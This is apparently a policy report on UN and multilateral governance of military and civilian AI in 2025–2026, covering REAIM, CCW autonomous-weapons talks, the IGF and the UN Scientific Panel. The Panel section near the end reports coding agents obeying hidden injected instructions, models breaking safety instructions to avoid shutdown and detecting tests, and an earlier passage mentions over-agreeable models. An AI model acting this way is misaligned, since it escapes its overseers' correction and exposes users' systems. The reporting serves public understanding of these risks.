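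After the summit, Horowitz and Kahn concluded in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that both powers seemed increasingly detached from REAIM, at least for the moment. The United States has also suspended work on its own 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which many of its allies had supported. But it has rejected REAIM less firmly than a UN role, so the summits may still be easier for it to rejoin. Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

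### The June 2026 exchanges in Geneva

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, organised the informal exchanges of 15–17 June 2026 and had to send the First Committee a factual summary. They were open to all states and to researchers, companies, civil society groups and the Red Cross. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls the exchanges the first meeting of their kind under UN auspices.

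Over 13 sessions, participants discussed what "AI in the military domain" means and the stages of a system's life, then turned to nuclear weapons, cyber operations, and chemical and biological weapons. They paid particular attention to decision-support systems, which suggest targets or courses of action but leave the final choice to a person. One example was Maven, which US forces had used to help find targets in Iran earlier in the year. Many participants warned that such systems speed up decisions and leave less time for human judgement, which could lead to more civilian deaths or unintended escalation.

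The participants did not agree on a response. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to sharing information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Most participants agreed only that more talks would be useful.

The United States did not attend. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) reports that Israel and most of the large technology companies that supply armed forces also took no active part. The states that attended could discuss Maven, but they could not question the government that uses it or hear much from the industry that builds such systems.

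Much of the debate was about where to continue the talks. Most states wanted a new process at the UN, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Several wanted the group to focus on a few topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. China supported a new process. Russia said it could accept one that worked by consensus and included all the major powers. It proposed using the UN Disarmament Commission, an existing advisory body that any one state can block. The United States had already prevented the Commission from meeting formally in 2026 by objecting to an agenda item on emerging technologies, so the proposal was unlikely to produce results soon.

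UNIDIR made its clearest contribution to the official discussion in the single hour set aside for norms. Persi Paoli argued that states should build on the rules they had already developed for AI in general, such as UNESCO's ethical principles and the Global Digital Compact, instead of starting again. This would be difficult under the UN's division of labour, because diplomats had excluded military uses from the Compact. Joris and colleagues, who work for human rights organisations, agree with Persi Paoli and point out that armed forces often use AI that companies first developed for civilian customers.

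UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence and held its second Global Conference the same week, so diplomats who had come to Geneva for the official talks could stay for the expert ones.

### The First Committee in autumn 2026

The First Committee would vote on the resolutions in October, but the parties to the CCW would not decide the future of their talks on autonomous weapons until November. A new working group might duplicate those talks, and many states wanted to know the outcome before they committed themselves. Waiting for the CCW decision would have delayed the resolutions' sponsors by a year.

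Their third text provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. The name suggests a less ambitious process than a working group, whose members would normally try to agree on recommendations. The committee approved the text on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. The full Assembly votes after the committee, and in the two previous years it did so in December.

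In the debate before the vote, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. Pakistan pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the United States said the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain". "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

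States have asked for slightly more in each resolution: first a report, then a meeting, and now a dialogue. This gradual approach has kept support above 160 states, but it has also meant that, after three years, no state has had to change how it buys or uses military AI.

### Did the RAISE themes shape these texts?

Several RAISE themes appear in what states have adopted or discussed, but most of these ideas were already in circulation when UNIDIR published its brief in 2024.

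| RAISE theme | Where it appears in official texts and talks | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle management | Resolution 79/239 opens with it; the June 2026 exchanges covered each stage | General Assembly resolution 78/265 on civilian AI, March 2024 |
| Data practices | Delegates at the June 2026 exchanges discussed data mostly as a technical matter | Call to action of the first REAIM summit, February 2023 |
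| Destabilization | Resolution 79/239 lists arms races, miscalculation, escalation and proliferation | General Assembly resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons, December 2023 |

The expert talks and the negotiated text match most closely on life-cycle management. In the first paragraph of resolution 79/239 (UN General Assembly, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, 2024), states affirm that international law applies "throughout the life cycle" of military AI. Afina and Persi Paoli had argued for much the same approach a few months earlier. However, the Assembly had already listed the stages of a system's life, from before design to decommissioning, in its resolution on civilian AI in March 2024, the month of the Bellagio meeting. The Red Cross was also working on the idea. Alexi Drew of the Red Cross was the speaker on life-cycle management at RAISE's session at the 2025 Internet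 Governance Forum, according to Digital Watch.

Progress on data practices has been more limited. States at the first summit in 2023 called for checks on data quality and data protection from the design phase onwards, and the recommendations in the RAISE brief went further. Three years after the summit, Joris and colleagues found that delegates in Geneva still largely treated data as a neutral input. Few asked whether an armed force had a legal basis for collecting it. A target list built from biometric records or intercepted phone calls, for example, raises privacy questions before anyone fires a weapon.

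The risks under "destabilization" are the least distinctive. States listed an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and proliferation to armed groups in their first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023. A later Austrian-led resolution, summarised by Stop Killer Robots, contains a longer version of that list. Any diplomat drafting the text on military AI could have used such a list as a starting point.

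The overlap therefore points mainly to a common origin. In the brief, Afina and Persi Paoli attribute RAISE's choice of subject to both the American Political Declaration and REAIM, so governments had set much of the agenda before the experts met. RAISE's membership also suggests a common origin, since it includes an official from the Dutch foreign ministry, and Dutch diplomats help write the resolutions.

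UNIDIR may still have had some influence. Its consultations gave more governments a chance to comment on a process that the Netherlands and South Korea had started. Its researchers also explained the same ideas at each stage, which probably helped delegates who were new to the subject. But the texts alone cannot confirm whether ideas spread this way. Better evidence would be a delegation introducing a draft and crediting UNIDIR for a proposal that first appeared in one of the institute's papers.

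UNIDIR involves companies in RAISE and addresses recommendations to them. This part of the approach has clearly not carried over to the official exchanges, which dealt almost entirely with states and gave little attention to what governments should require of their suppliers.

### The CCW talks on autonomous weapons

Treaty talks on AI in weapons have covered a narrower subject for much longer. In 2016 the parties to the CCW created a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. The user may not know exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify if its operator makes those decisions, and some autonomous weapons use no AI (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

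The group's early arguments over definitions were one reason Afina and Persi Paoli did not seek universal ones in the RAISE brief, so in this case the experts learned from the negotiators.

In 2023 the parties gave the group the more practical task of formulating "by consensus" the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (CCW meeting documents, 2025). The experts could thus work on prohibitions and restrictions without first deciding whether these would be legally binding. By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained a provisional description of the weapons, on the condition that no part of the text had reached consensus until all of it had.

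The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the UN (2026). To reach agreement, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a draft in Geneva and removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026).

Even so, more than 70 states, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, had said by August that the text was good enough to start negotiating, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty. That would be a strong position in the General Assembly, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision that a small majority supports.

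The rule covers procedure as well as substance, so a state can hold up a meeting before anyone discusses weapons. Russia did this in November 2024. It refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted the role of observers, so the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

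### The setback of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for a review conference, which they hold every few years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. The seven wanted to finish the negotiations within a year. About 100 countries supported binding rules.

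Russia led the resistance. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings early in the week. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* relays a Guardian report in which diplomats accused the Russian delegation of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegation had looked for a statement that everyone could accept.

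Russia caused most of the disruption, but it was not alone in resisting a treaty. The United States and Israel also opposed a commitment to binding rules. According to RBC-Ukraine, the United States had suggested taking five years to agree on a negotiating mandate. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. South Korea also leads the resolutions on military AI and pays for some of UNIDIR's work. It is willing to promote responsible use in a voluntary text, but opposes a new law on autonomous weapons.

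China was among the states that said they supported a new protocol or were open to one. Just Security had expected China to be cautious about anything that would limit its current military advantages.

The review conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiation", so the final text says "elaboration", as Curs de Guvernare's *Reglementarea folosirii „roboților ucigași”, amânată la ONU* reports. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding outcome was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She regretted that procedural disputes had left no time to review how states were applying the convention's existing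 rules, which is the main purpose of a review conference.

The new mandate improves on the old one by letting the experts draft an instrument and not only its elements. But they must still work by consensus, so Russia or any other party can block agreement on both the text and its legal status in 2028.

### Whether existing law is enough

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. Nobody at the conference claimed that autonomous weapons were exempt, and some delegations argued that these rules are sufficient. That argument has some force, because the rules apply even to weapons that nobody had imagined when states wrote them, while a treaty tied to today's technology could soon be out of date. A state that already follows the rules might also gain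 little from a new treaty while accepting limits that its rivals ignore.

States that want a treaty reply that autonomous weapons make it difficult to exercise the judgement the rules require. Suppose a commander releases a weapon programmed to attack vehicles of a certain shape within a set area. Only military trucks are there at the time, but an hour later a civilian lorry of the same shape drives in. The commander may have taken reasonable precautions at launch, and nobody decided whether to attack the lorry. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns that users who cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects will struggle to comply with the rules that protect civilians. The UN human rights office adds that it may be unclear who is accountable, and that armed groups and criminals could obtain such weapons.

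The disagreement is mostly about who should decide whether a weapon is acceptable, and when. Under existing law, each state judges for itself, and others can usually object only after an attack. With a treaty, states would agree in advance that some weapons are unacceptable. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people and to restrict the rest, and Stop Killer Robots wants similar rules. A defender of existing law could argue that many unpredictable weapons are already illegal. But if so, a specific ban should barely restrict a law-abiding state. That makes the major military powers' resistance look more like a wish to keep their options open.

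### What happens next

Supporters of a treaty can continue in the CCW until 2028 or go elsewhere. In October 2026, 163 states backed a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, up from 156 for the previous year's resolution on autonomous weapons. After the conference, the Red Cross urged states to find a way to act on that vote. Some observers and former military officials also want talks outside the consensus system. States have done this before, when they agreed the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW.

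A treaty negotiated elsewhere would come sooner and probably be stricter, but Russia and the United States would probably stay outside it. The sponsors of the military AI resolutions face the same choice. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might persuade both powers to take part in a new UN process, because they could block any result they disliked. The sponsors also learned from the November conference how Russia might use such a rule.

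The treaty's supporters will also lose an advocate when António Guterres, who had set a 2026 deadline for an agreement, leaves office as Secretary-General at the end of the year. The expert group will begin its new mandate under his successor.

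## What the Internet Governance Forum does about AI

Participants in the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) do not negotiate agreements, so nobody can block one, as a single state can at the CCW. They also have a wider choice of subjects than some other UN forums. Resolution 79/325 excludes military AI from the work of the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, but it does not apply to the IGF, and in June 2025 UNIDIR brought RAISE to the forum's annual meeting in Norway. AI is now the subject people most often ask the IGF to cover, although they are mainly interested in ethics and human rights.

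### How an IGF year runs

A Multistakeholder Advisory Group plans each annual meeting. The UN Secretary-General appoints its members from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community, meaning the engineers and organisations that keep the internet running. The IGF (2026) reports that in 2025 the Secretary-General chose all 40 members from people who had served on the group before or on the working group that preceded the IGF. The aim was to have experienced people in place while member states reviewed the forum's mandate. A Leadership Panel, chaired by the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, advises on strategy and tries to raise the forum's profile.

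The host country co-chairs the preparations and proposes a theme but does not have the final say. Kenya, the host for 2026, suggested "Governing the Future of Intelligence". According to the IGF (2026), participants at a planning meeting in Nairobi in June liked the ambition but wanted the title to mention the internet, and they worried about how people would interpret the word "governing". Kenya and the advisory group settled on "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility".

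The public can influence the programme by suggesting themes for the meeting and, later, by proposing sessions. Any person or group may propose a workshop, the main type of session. Governments and international organisations can also apply to hold "open forums" about their own activities (IGF, 2026).

Members of the advisory group score the workshops individually, and their average score decides the ranking. In the 2026 criteria, the IGF (2026) gave 30 per cent of the score to content, 20 per cent each to the topic and the diversity of the team, and 15 per cent each to the policy questions and the plan for involving the audience. A good mix of regions and professions in the team can therefore add as much to the score as a well-chosen topic.

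Competition for workshop places has increased sharply. The advisory group accepted 92 of 203 workshop proposals for the 2024 meeting (IGF, 2024). A year later it accepted 51 of 400, or about one in eight (IGF, 2025).

The IGF's work continues between its annual meetings. Policy Networks each study one subject throughout the year and can hold consultations, write reports and make recommendations, according to CADE's *IGF 2026 preparations begin as MAG approves four policy networks* (2026). The four networks for 2026 cover AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure. The advisory group chose them after reviewing more than 60 proposals from the IGF community. The IGF also has 32 Dynamic Coalitions, groups that form around a shared interest.

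National, regional and youth forums hold their own meetings under the IGF name or in association with it. In a report to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, the IGF counted 177 of these forums, with more than 15,000 participants a year between them. They give people who cannot travel to the global meeting a chance to take part.

### From a discussion to an "IGF message"

After each annual meeting, the IGF condenses the session reports into a short set of key points under each theme. It names these "messages" after the host city, so the 2025 set is the Lillestrøm IGF Messages. They appear at the end of the meeting's summary report, with the other outputs.

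Participants do not vote on the messages or sign them. The 2025 meeting had more than 260 sessions, so the points that get into the messages tend to be general. CADE's *The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2025 Summary Report* (2025) lists concerns about misinformation, fraud and cyber conflict among the main conclusions. Few governments would dispute these concerns, but a negotiator looking for specific wording would learn more from the transcript of a single session.

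The IGF reports each year to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which follows up on the decisions of the World Summit on the Information Society. Member states have now asked the IGF to send its results to other UN bodies, including the agencies that carry out the summit's goals. No comparable procedure exists for companies or national governments. Whether they see an IGF message depends mostly on whether one of their staff attended the forum or reads its report.

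### How much of the programme is about AI

The IGF groups its sessions by broad theme. In 2025 the four themes were digital trust and resilience, sustainable innovation, universal access and rights, and international cooperation. AI sessions were therefore spread across the programme, and their overall share is hard to establish, but they were prominent. On 25 June, the plenary hall hosted one session on the governance of AI and another on the IGF's own role in it (IGF, 2025). That day also included open forums on how parliaments regulate AI and on an AI toolkit from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

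The call for themes gives a better idea of demand. In 2026, 232 people and organisations made 644 choices from a list of 11 themes (IGF, 2026). AI received the most, with 19.9 per cent of the choices, followed by cybersecurity and trust with 13.2 per cent. AI made up 26.8 per cent of African respondents' choices but only 12.1 per cent of those from Asia and the Pacific. Africans were also the largest regional group, so they accounted for about half of all the choices for AI.

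Respondents could then pick specific issues within each theme. They chose AI ethics and human rights 65 times, more than any other issue in the survey, and AI risks 41 times. Nobody chose lethal autonomous weapons. The survey listed them under emerging technologies instead of AI, so some people who cared about the subject may have missed them. Even so, the result suggests that the IGF's regular participants do not see the forum as a place to discuss weapons.

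### The Policy Network on AI

The Policy Network on AI is the IGF's main standing group on the subject. Its members meet online and collect views from the wider IGF community. The advisory group appointed Rajendra Pratap Gupta and Audace Niyonkuru to guide the network for 2026.

In mid-2025 the network was working on a set of key messages and a list of international AI forums, according to notes published by the IGF. The list could help a small foreign ministry decide which meetings to attend. The network had also begun a policy brief on its own future and the IGF's. It collected ideas at a main session in Lillestrøm, in a webinar and through a survey open until September. The brief was to suggest how the IGF could have the most impact as "the central platform for multistakeholder discussions on AI governance".

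The UN General Assembly resolution that made the IGF permanent has four paragraphs on AI. They mention the Global Digital Compact, training for developing countries, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but not the IGF. Elsewhere, states called the IGF the primary multistakeholder platform for internet governance, "including emerging issues", so its network can continue to work on AI. But governments have created a separate meeting on AI, the Global Dialogue, and officials with limited time may attend that instead.

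### UNIDIR's workshop in Lillestrøm

UNIDIR's one-hour workshop on 26 June 2025 was a rare IGF session about AI and international security. Yasmin Afina moderated in person, and three speakers associated with RAISE joined online: Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Michael Karimian of Microsoft and Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

Jingjie He gave the example of Amnesty International, which worked with the company Element AI and almost 29,000 volunteers on tools that analyse satellite images to help people monitor the war in Darfur, Sudan. But attackers can mislead such systems. Jingjie He also argued that armed forces have a selfish reason to test AI properly, because a poorly designed system endangers their own soldiers as well as civilians.

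Karimian said that companies are often the first to notice a risk because they build the systems, so they should document what their products can and cannot do, monitor them and allow audits. Karimian added that companies should check what military customers do with their products and refuse support if they cannot reduce a serious risk of abuse.

Drew used humanitarian aid to explain why safeguards have to start at the design stage. If an aid agency distributes supplies in a poor country using a model trained on data from rich countries, the model may favour the wrong groups, and a test carried out elsewhere will not reveal the error. If the agency has bought a system it does not understand, its staff cannot explain to people why they received nothing. A check at the end would come too late to correct the earlier choices. Drew suggested that governments make compliance with humanitarian law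 a condition of purchase.

Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian naval officer who studies AI, warned from the audience that a system might tell commanders what they want to hear, and that in battle they might accept the answer quickly and overlook the law. Drew acknowledged that some language models are too agreeable. Drew said soldiers need to know how a system fails, and that in some situations armed forces should not use it at all.

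George Aden Maggett, a judge at Egypt's Supreme Court, asked who is responsible for reducing the risks when a few companies in powerful countries control the technology. All three speakers replied that everyone is, which is a weak answer to a judge concerned about civilians dying without anyone being held to account. Karimian was more specific, saying that states must protect human rights, companies must respect them and victims have a right to a remedy. Karimian added that this has been the accepted position for years but is hard to apply.

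The speakers also differed on openness. Karimian hoped that military AI would become more transparent, but Jingjie He doubted that companies would reveal their algorithms, because they tend to call the algorithms intellectual property and ask buyers to trust the results.

Digital Watch published a full transcript, but it is hard to find a later decision that resulted from the workshop. Afina told participants that their answers to an online poll would inform UNIDIR's work. Two of the session's ideas, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the use of government contracts to set standards, also appear in UNIDIR's plans for its industry framework. But the RAISE brief had already recommended procurement guidelines in 2024, and Microsoft contributes to the framework directly, so both ideas could have reached the framework without the IGF.

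The workshop did more to expose RAISE's ideas to outsiders. The roundtable's public list includes nobody from the Arab states, for example, whereas at the IGF an Egyptian judge could question a Microsoft representative in public. Such questioning is useful, though hard to measure, because the companies and officials who write guidelines on military AI rarely have to answer to people from countries that only experience its effects.

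### Is a forum without decisions useful?

People have argued about the IGF's value for most of its history. Critics see a talking shop that repeats the same discussions each year. Respondents to the 2026 call for themes asked the IGF to move from dialogue to measurable commitments and to follow up on past discussions. The Arab Media Union wanted performance indicators and special sessions to review progress between meetings, according to WAM's *Arab Media Union proposes vision to strengthen global digital governance* (2026). Participants at a 2025 event recorded in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #79 Wgig+20 Glancing Backward and Looking Forward* said the forum struggles with controversial topics.

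Governments that support the IGF also want more from it. At a session in Lillestrøm on the forum's future, Maggie Jones of the British government called for "more output", and the Norwegian minister Karianne Tung wanted the IGF to communicate its messages better so that policymakers could use them. Digital Watch's *High Level Session 5 Charting the Path Forward for the WSis+20 Review* (2025) also quotes an audience member who complained about preaching to people who already agree.

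At the same session, Kurtis Lindqvist of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, defended the existing model. Lindqvist said that people can talk openly at the IGF because they are under no pressure to negotiate, and that a more rigid or political format could destroy one of the few places where they do so. The APC (2026), a network of civil society groups that works on digital rights, values the IGF for similar reasons. Its members use the forum to discuss subjects that some governments would prefer to avoid, such as internet shutdowns, censorship and the lack of corporate accountability.

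The disputes over specific policies at REAIM and observers at the CCW support Lindqvist's argument. If IGF messages contained commitments, governments would have more reason to fight over the wording and who could write it.

But the IGF could do much of what its critics want without negotiation. For example, it could publish a yearly account of who had used its previous messages. Even a short account would be informative, because it would suggest to participants that few people had used them. The Leadership Panel wants to go further and give the forum a stronger institutional structure, but others at the 2025 meeting warned against this, according to Digital Watch's *IGF 2025* (2025).

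The claim that governments and large companies have drifted away is only partly right. More than 9,000 people from 165 countries took part in the 2025 meeting, in person or online, making it one of the best attended so far. Norway's prime minister spoke. But attendance figures do not show whether the people who make decisions came, and the IGF's own progress report lists the private sector and parliaments among the groups that had been "under-engaged". In the 2026 call for themes, civil society groups sent 44 per cent of the responses, companies 18 per cent and governments 16 per cent. Responding is not the same as attending, but it takes much less effort, so the low figures for companies and governments are not encouraging.

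Defenders of the IGF sometimes overstate its influence. Lindqvist credited it with helping to connect more than five billion people and with enabling enormous economic growth. Jones noted that the share of the world's population online had risen from 17 per cent in 2005 to 67 per cent. The IGF existed for almost all of that period, but cheap smartphones and large private investments in networks are a more obvious explanation.

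The IGF's own permanent mandate is a better documented case. Tung called it a "key priority" for Norway at the Lillestrøm meeting, where many others supported it. The Kenyan and Albanian ambassadors who led the UN review were there to collect views. They also set up a sounding board of people from outside government, drawn from the IGF's advisory group and Leadership Panel, to pass on comments during the negotiations. Member states adopted the proposal six months after the meeting.

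In this case, an idea can be traced from an IGF discussion to a UN resolution. But Norway could have made the same request in New York, and it is not surprising that people at the IGF agreed it should continue. AI is a harder test because governments and companies have competing interests in it. The Policy Network had hoped for a central role on AI, but the resolution did not include one.

### The permanent mandate

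The resolution that made the IGF permanent nearly failed. Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, reports that objections late in the negotiations affected several dozen paragraphs, and that a compromise text met similar objections a few days before the deadline. The President of the General Assembly intervened, and states adopted the resolution by consensus on 17 December 2025. The dispute was mainly about issues other than the IGF. Digital Watch's *Morning session* records that many speakers at the Assembly's meeting praised the forum and welcomed its new status.

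The timing probably helped the IGF become permanent. The UN was in a financial crisis, and Digital Watch observed little enthusiasm for new bodies, so keeping an existing forum was easier to support than creating another. The IGF no longer has to win a renewal every few years, although its secretariat still depends on a voluntary trust fund.

In return, states asked for a stronger secretariat and for the IGF to involve more people from developing countries, produce more substantial results and report on its progress every year. They also asked UN bodies to take the IGF's results into account, which gives its messages a more definite audience than before. This request covers only the UN system, so companies and national governments can still ignore the messages.

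The most delicate request is for governments to hold a dialogue at the IGF with other participants present. This could bring back officials who see little reason to attend a conference that makes no decisions. It could also become the part of the meeting that matters, with companies and civil society groups watching rather than taking part. The advisory group supports a Government Dialogue but insists that it remain part of the IGF's usual format, in which all groups participate as equals.

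### The Nairobi programme

The 21st annual meeting takes place in Nairobi and online on 14–18 December 2026. Kenya, which hosted the IGF in 2011, will be the first African country to host it twice, according to HapaKenya's *Kenya to reclaim Global stage as host of 2026 Internet Governance Forum* (2026). The IGF (2026) expects more than 9,000 participants and over 250 sessions, about the same as in Norway.

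This year's overall theme refers to AI, unlike the 2025 theme, "Building Digital Governance Together". The IGF asked organisers to fit their proposals to the new theme. The Policy Network on AI will continue as one of the four networks. The IGF's programme for young people also deals with AI governance this year. In May it held a session at EuroDIG, the European regional forum, on deepfakes and "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people (EuroDIG's *From Deepfakes to “Nudification”* (2026)). APC plans to contribute to discussions on how people in developing countries see AI.

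The advisory group has agreed to try "Policy Labs", in which participants work on solutions to problems that new technologies create for the internet. Several respondents to the call for themes had asked for this kind of session. The labs may produce more practical ideas than a panel discussion, but the IGF will still need people outside the sessions to adopt them.

UNIDIR could not repeat its Lillestrøm workshop in the same form in Nairobi. The rules for 2026 require at least three speakers on site, including the moderator, and Afina was the only speaker on site in Lillestrøm. Two more plane tickets are a real cost for an institute that depends on donations. Nairobi would still be a good place for such a session, because Kenya will host the next REAIM summit there four months later.

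## What the Global Digital Compact set up, and what its first meeting produced

At the Internet Governance Forum, AI shares time with every other digital subject. In the Global Digital Compact, UN member states promised a Global Dialogue on AI alone and a Scientific Panel to supply it with evidence. The Panel's first report, published in July 2026, discusses security at length. The Dialogue met a few days later, but the points of agreement its co-chairs drew from the meeting barely address security.

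### What states committed to

AI governance is the last of the Compact's five objectives. States made four broad commitments: to study AI's direction and possible effects, to make national approaches to governing it more compatible, to help developing countries build, use and govern AI systems, and to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight. They also asked the Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary financing to help developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure.

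The four commitments have no measurable targets, so a government could claim to meet them with almost any AI policy. The promise to create two new bodies was more specific, and states kept it within a year by adopting resolution 79/325. The President of the General Assembly formally launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, as Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* reports.

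### How the Scientific Panel works

More than 2,600 people applied for the Panel's 40 seats, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General considered expertise, region, gender and government nominations when drawing up the list that the General Assembly approved. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, the most the rules allow. Iran, Israel and Russia have one each. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs. The rules require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

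The Panel may assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, but only by bringing together existing research, and only outside the military domain. It has no power to inspect a company or demand its data. The Panel presents its report to governments at the Global Dialogue each year, and the co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear members' views.

Governments do not approve the AI panel's text, whereas they agree the main summary of the UN's climate panel line by line. This lets the AI panel work much faster. It first met in March 2026 and finished a preliminary report about three months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The drawback is that no government has accepted the findings, so a diplomat who dislikes one can ignore it. Even the panel's members are not committed to every point, since the report reflects only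 their "broad consensus".

### What 1,500 submissions asked for

Preparations for the Dialogue began in January 2026 with regional, thematic and online consultations. Resolution 79/325 lists seven subjects for discussion, which the organisers grouped into four themes, as the United Nations explains on the Dialogue's website:

- the opportunities and wider implications of AI
- the divide between countries that have AI capacity and those that lack it, including access to open-source models
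- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the compatibility of different countries' rules
- human rights, including transparency, accountability and human oversight

The grouping split the question of how to keep AI systems under control, putting technical safety in the third theme and human oversight in the fourth.

Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to a UN press release carried in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A longer version of the release, EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, adds that more than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July. The release gives only the order of priorities, so the size of the gap and the number of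 governments that replied are unclear.

The two priorities overlap more than the ranking suggests. Most UN members are developing countries, and many of their governments have few people who can test an AI system or investigate a failure. They need those people before they can do much about safety. But the resolution's section on capacity also covers access to AI applications and high-performance computing. Giving a ministry new AI tools without trained security staff leaves it with more systems that nobody there can protect.

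"Safety" was an equally broad term, and an organisation could rank it first without thinking mainly of weapons or loss of control. In a joint submission, the Centre for Communication Governance and Global Network Initiative (2026) asked the Dialogue to look beyond nuclear and biological risks and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. They also raised the treatment of workers who label data for AI companies.

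The governments' ranking matters most for security topics, because governments will negotiate any agreed conclusions in 2027. Proposals that also build capacity, such as training national teams to respond to AI incidents, should win support fairly easily. Limits on the most powerful models will be harder to agree on, because they would offer most governments little immediate help and would place demands on the few countries where the leading developers are based.

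### What the Panel found on security

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives its most detailed security evidence on cyber operations. In spring 2026, advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos found many unknown flaws in widely used software. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that allowed an attacker to crash a computer remotely with two malformed data packets. With the help of such models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce known flaws, the top score rose from 22.6 per cent to 83.1 per cent in a year.

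Attackers and defenders can both use this ability. Developers responded by giving only selected organisations access to the models, so private companies decided whose software would be checked first. The Panel noted that this affects countries unequally and that access is becoming a matter for international policy.

AI agents can also be targets. When attackers hid instructions in documents or code that AI coding agents would read, the agents ran malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. An organisation that gives an agent access to its files therefore gives outsiders a new way to reach those files.

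The Panel concluded that nobody has a reliable method for keeping highly autonomous systems under control. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can also tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour during an evaluation may not continue afterwards. The Panel warned that adding a human reviewer does not automatically help. It suggested that people focus on decisions that involve high uncertainty, ethical judgement or results that software cannot check.

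The evidence on biological weapons is less settled. Studies show that AI is reducing the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but the Panel could not say how large the risk is or when it might lead to a deliberately caused pandemic. The Panel's mandate makes the subject harder to study, because the Panel treats military chemical and biological misuse as outside it. If a state weapons laboratory and a terrorist group asked a model the same question, the Panel could examine only the terrorist group's use.

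Models that anyone can download put the aims of capacity and safety in direct conflict. A country that runs such a model on its own computers can keep sensitive data at home, and no foreign company can cut off its access. But the developer cannot withdraw the model, and others can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The Panel sets out both sides but does not say which should prevail.

Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose most of the results that governments see, which is a problem for all these findings. The Panel had to rely on such information too. Its account of the cyber discoveries draws heavily on publications by Anthropic and Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. Independent scientists could contribute more if they had better access to the models.

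According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing for the Brookings Institution by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), the Panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. But the Panel's report comes close to recommending policy in places. The Panel wrote that human oversight should become a measurable objective and that rules on liability and incident reporting need to take account of who controls an AI agent. It also called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. A government that opposes a UN role in AI could reasonably see that as advice.

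### The Geneva meeting

The Dialogue took place at Geneva's Palexpo centre on 6–7 July 2026. Accounts of its size vary widely. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. The lowest figures, 2,200 people and over 100 countries, come from a talk by the two co-chairs, described in Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

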